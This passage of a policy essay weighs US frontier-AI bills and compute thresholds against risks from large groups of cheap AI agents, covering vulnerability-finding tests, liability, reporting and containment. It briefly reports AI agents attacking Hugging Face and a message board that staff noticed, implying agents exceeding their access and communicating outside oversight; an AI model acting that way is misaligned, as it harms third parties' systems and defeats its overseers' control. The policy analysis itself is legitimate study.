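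Commenters in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, also raised the false alarms and objected that finding a flaw in a few lines of code is far easier than finding it among a million. Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on how well these models would do searching a whole program without help. He replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them, as Anthropic's does for Mythos. Anthropic's system also lets Mythos run the software to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and the same check would remove many of the small models' false alarms.

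Fort argues for numbers much as people say Martel did. He says "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who must guess where to look. AISLE has reported 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used security library, and five in curl, a tool for transferring data. These reports are good evidence that a system can find serious flaws without Mythos. They aren't evidence that small models are enough, because AISLE uses many models, including some of Anthropic's. AISLE also benefits commercially if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

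The Decoder reports a second test, in which the security company Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open coding agent. Both models were publicly available but not cheap, so the test helps show whether Mythos was unique but provides little evidence about swarms.

Turning a flaw into a working attack was harder for the small models. They could discuss whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, but none came up with Mythos's solution to the main practical obstacle. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort didn't test. He thinks tools would narrow this gap, and says finding and fixing flaws matters more to defenders than building attacks. But the gap matters a great deal to a regulator worried about attackers.

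Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos doesn't depend on the model staying unique for long, because the company expected other models to catch up. Nobody in this dispute ran the test that would settle it. That test would give small models and Mythos the same whole programs, tools and budget, then count the real flaws, the false alarms and the hours people spend sorting them.

### The proposals in Congress

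Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in public draft in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They mention no duty on businesses that build groups from less advanced models.

A group of cheap models could fall outside the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as California, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a frontier model contributes materially to the harm. The text would probably apply if a frontier model planned an attack and cheap models carried it out, but it would not apply if every model in the group were below the threshold, even if the damage passed the bill's limits of 50 people killed or seriously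 injured or $1 billion in losses. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That could catch a dangerous model before customers built groups of agents from it, but might not affect groups that the developer runs internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on an unreleased model.

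The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so liability might not depend on whether one agent or 700 did the damage. The regulator could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A company would probably automate research with many agents, so this power is the closest any of the proposals comes to a rule about groups. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

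None of this would necessarily apply to a business running hundreds of small open models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as setting requirements for frontier AI, though the act would let states adopt stronger protections.

### Ways to cover groups, and their costs

A law could set a threshold on use, requiring cloud companies to report customers who run very large numbers of agents. Reporting would be fairly easy to automate, but the threshold would be hard to set. One low enough to catch Prime Intellect's 2,000 agents would also catch many harmless software projects. A criminal could also avoid being reported by splitting the work among several cloud companies or running small models on private machines.

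Putting duties on the business that deploys the group makes more sense in one respect, because it chooses the tools, the passwords and the number of agents. But far more companies would have to comply, and Congress has so far avoided this approach. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that an earlier House draft left most businesses that use AI outside its direct scope. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Franklin praising the July bill for sparing start-ups and covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. A narrower duty could apply only to groups that can move money, change important systems or reach outside networks without a person's approval.

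Regulators could also require tests of whole systems, but the number of possible combinations makes this difficult. Twenty models can form 1,140 different groups of three, before varying the tools or instructions, and a business might replace one of the models a week after the test. Testing a few common designs with the strongest available partner models, and repeating the test when a change adds new access or abilities, would be more practical.

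Incident reports cost less than any of these and don't require anyone to predict which groups are dangerous. But they arrive after something has gone wrong, and their value depends on what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act's July text ties its list of incidents to frontier models, so it would not cover a break-in by a group of small ones. A broader rule could cover any unauthorised access by AI agents, whatever models they ran on. It should probably also include near misses, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in June. More reports would need more people to sort them, and Singer and colleagues list this sorting among the choices California still has to make.

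Lawmakers could also require containment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought such a rule after the Hugging Face attack. A requirement to isolate dangerous tests from the internet would cover groups as well as single agents, but it would not cover agents that need internet access for their normal work.

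### The case for keeping model thresholds

Thresholds on training computation have practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows early which duties will apply. The European Commission says only a handful of companies currently make models with systemic risk, so a small regulator could deal with all of them.

Frontier models also still set the upper limit on what AI can do in most fields, and the worst incidents of 2026 involved advanced models that a threshold would probably cover. Mythos built a working attack where the small models had only suggested approaches. A regulator with ten evaluators would do better to start with the newest frontier models than with the thousands of groups that people could build from older ones.

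Testing frontier models gives some warning about cheap ones. If prices keep falling as they have, abilities that only a frontier model has this year may be cheap enough to run in a large group of agents next year or soon after. Regulators could use that time to fix vulnerable systems, as Anthropic tried to do by giving defenders early access to Mythos.

The same trend makes a fixed threshold less useful over time. If the training computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials must consider such progress when they review the threshold, but they can only raise it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.
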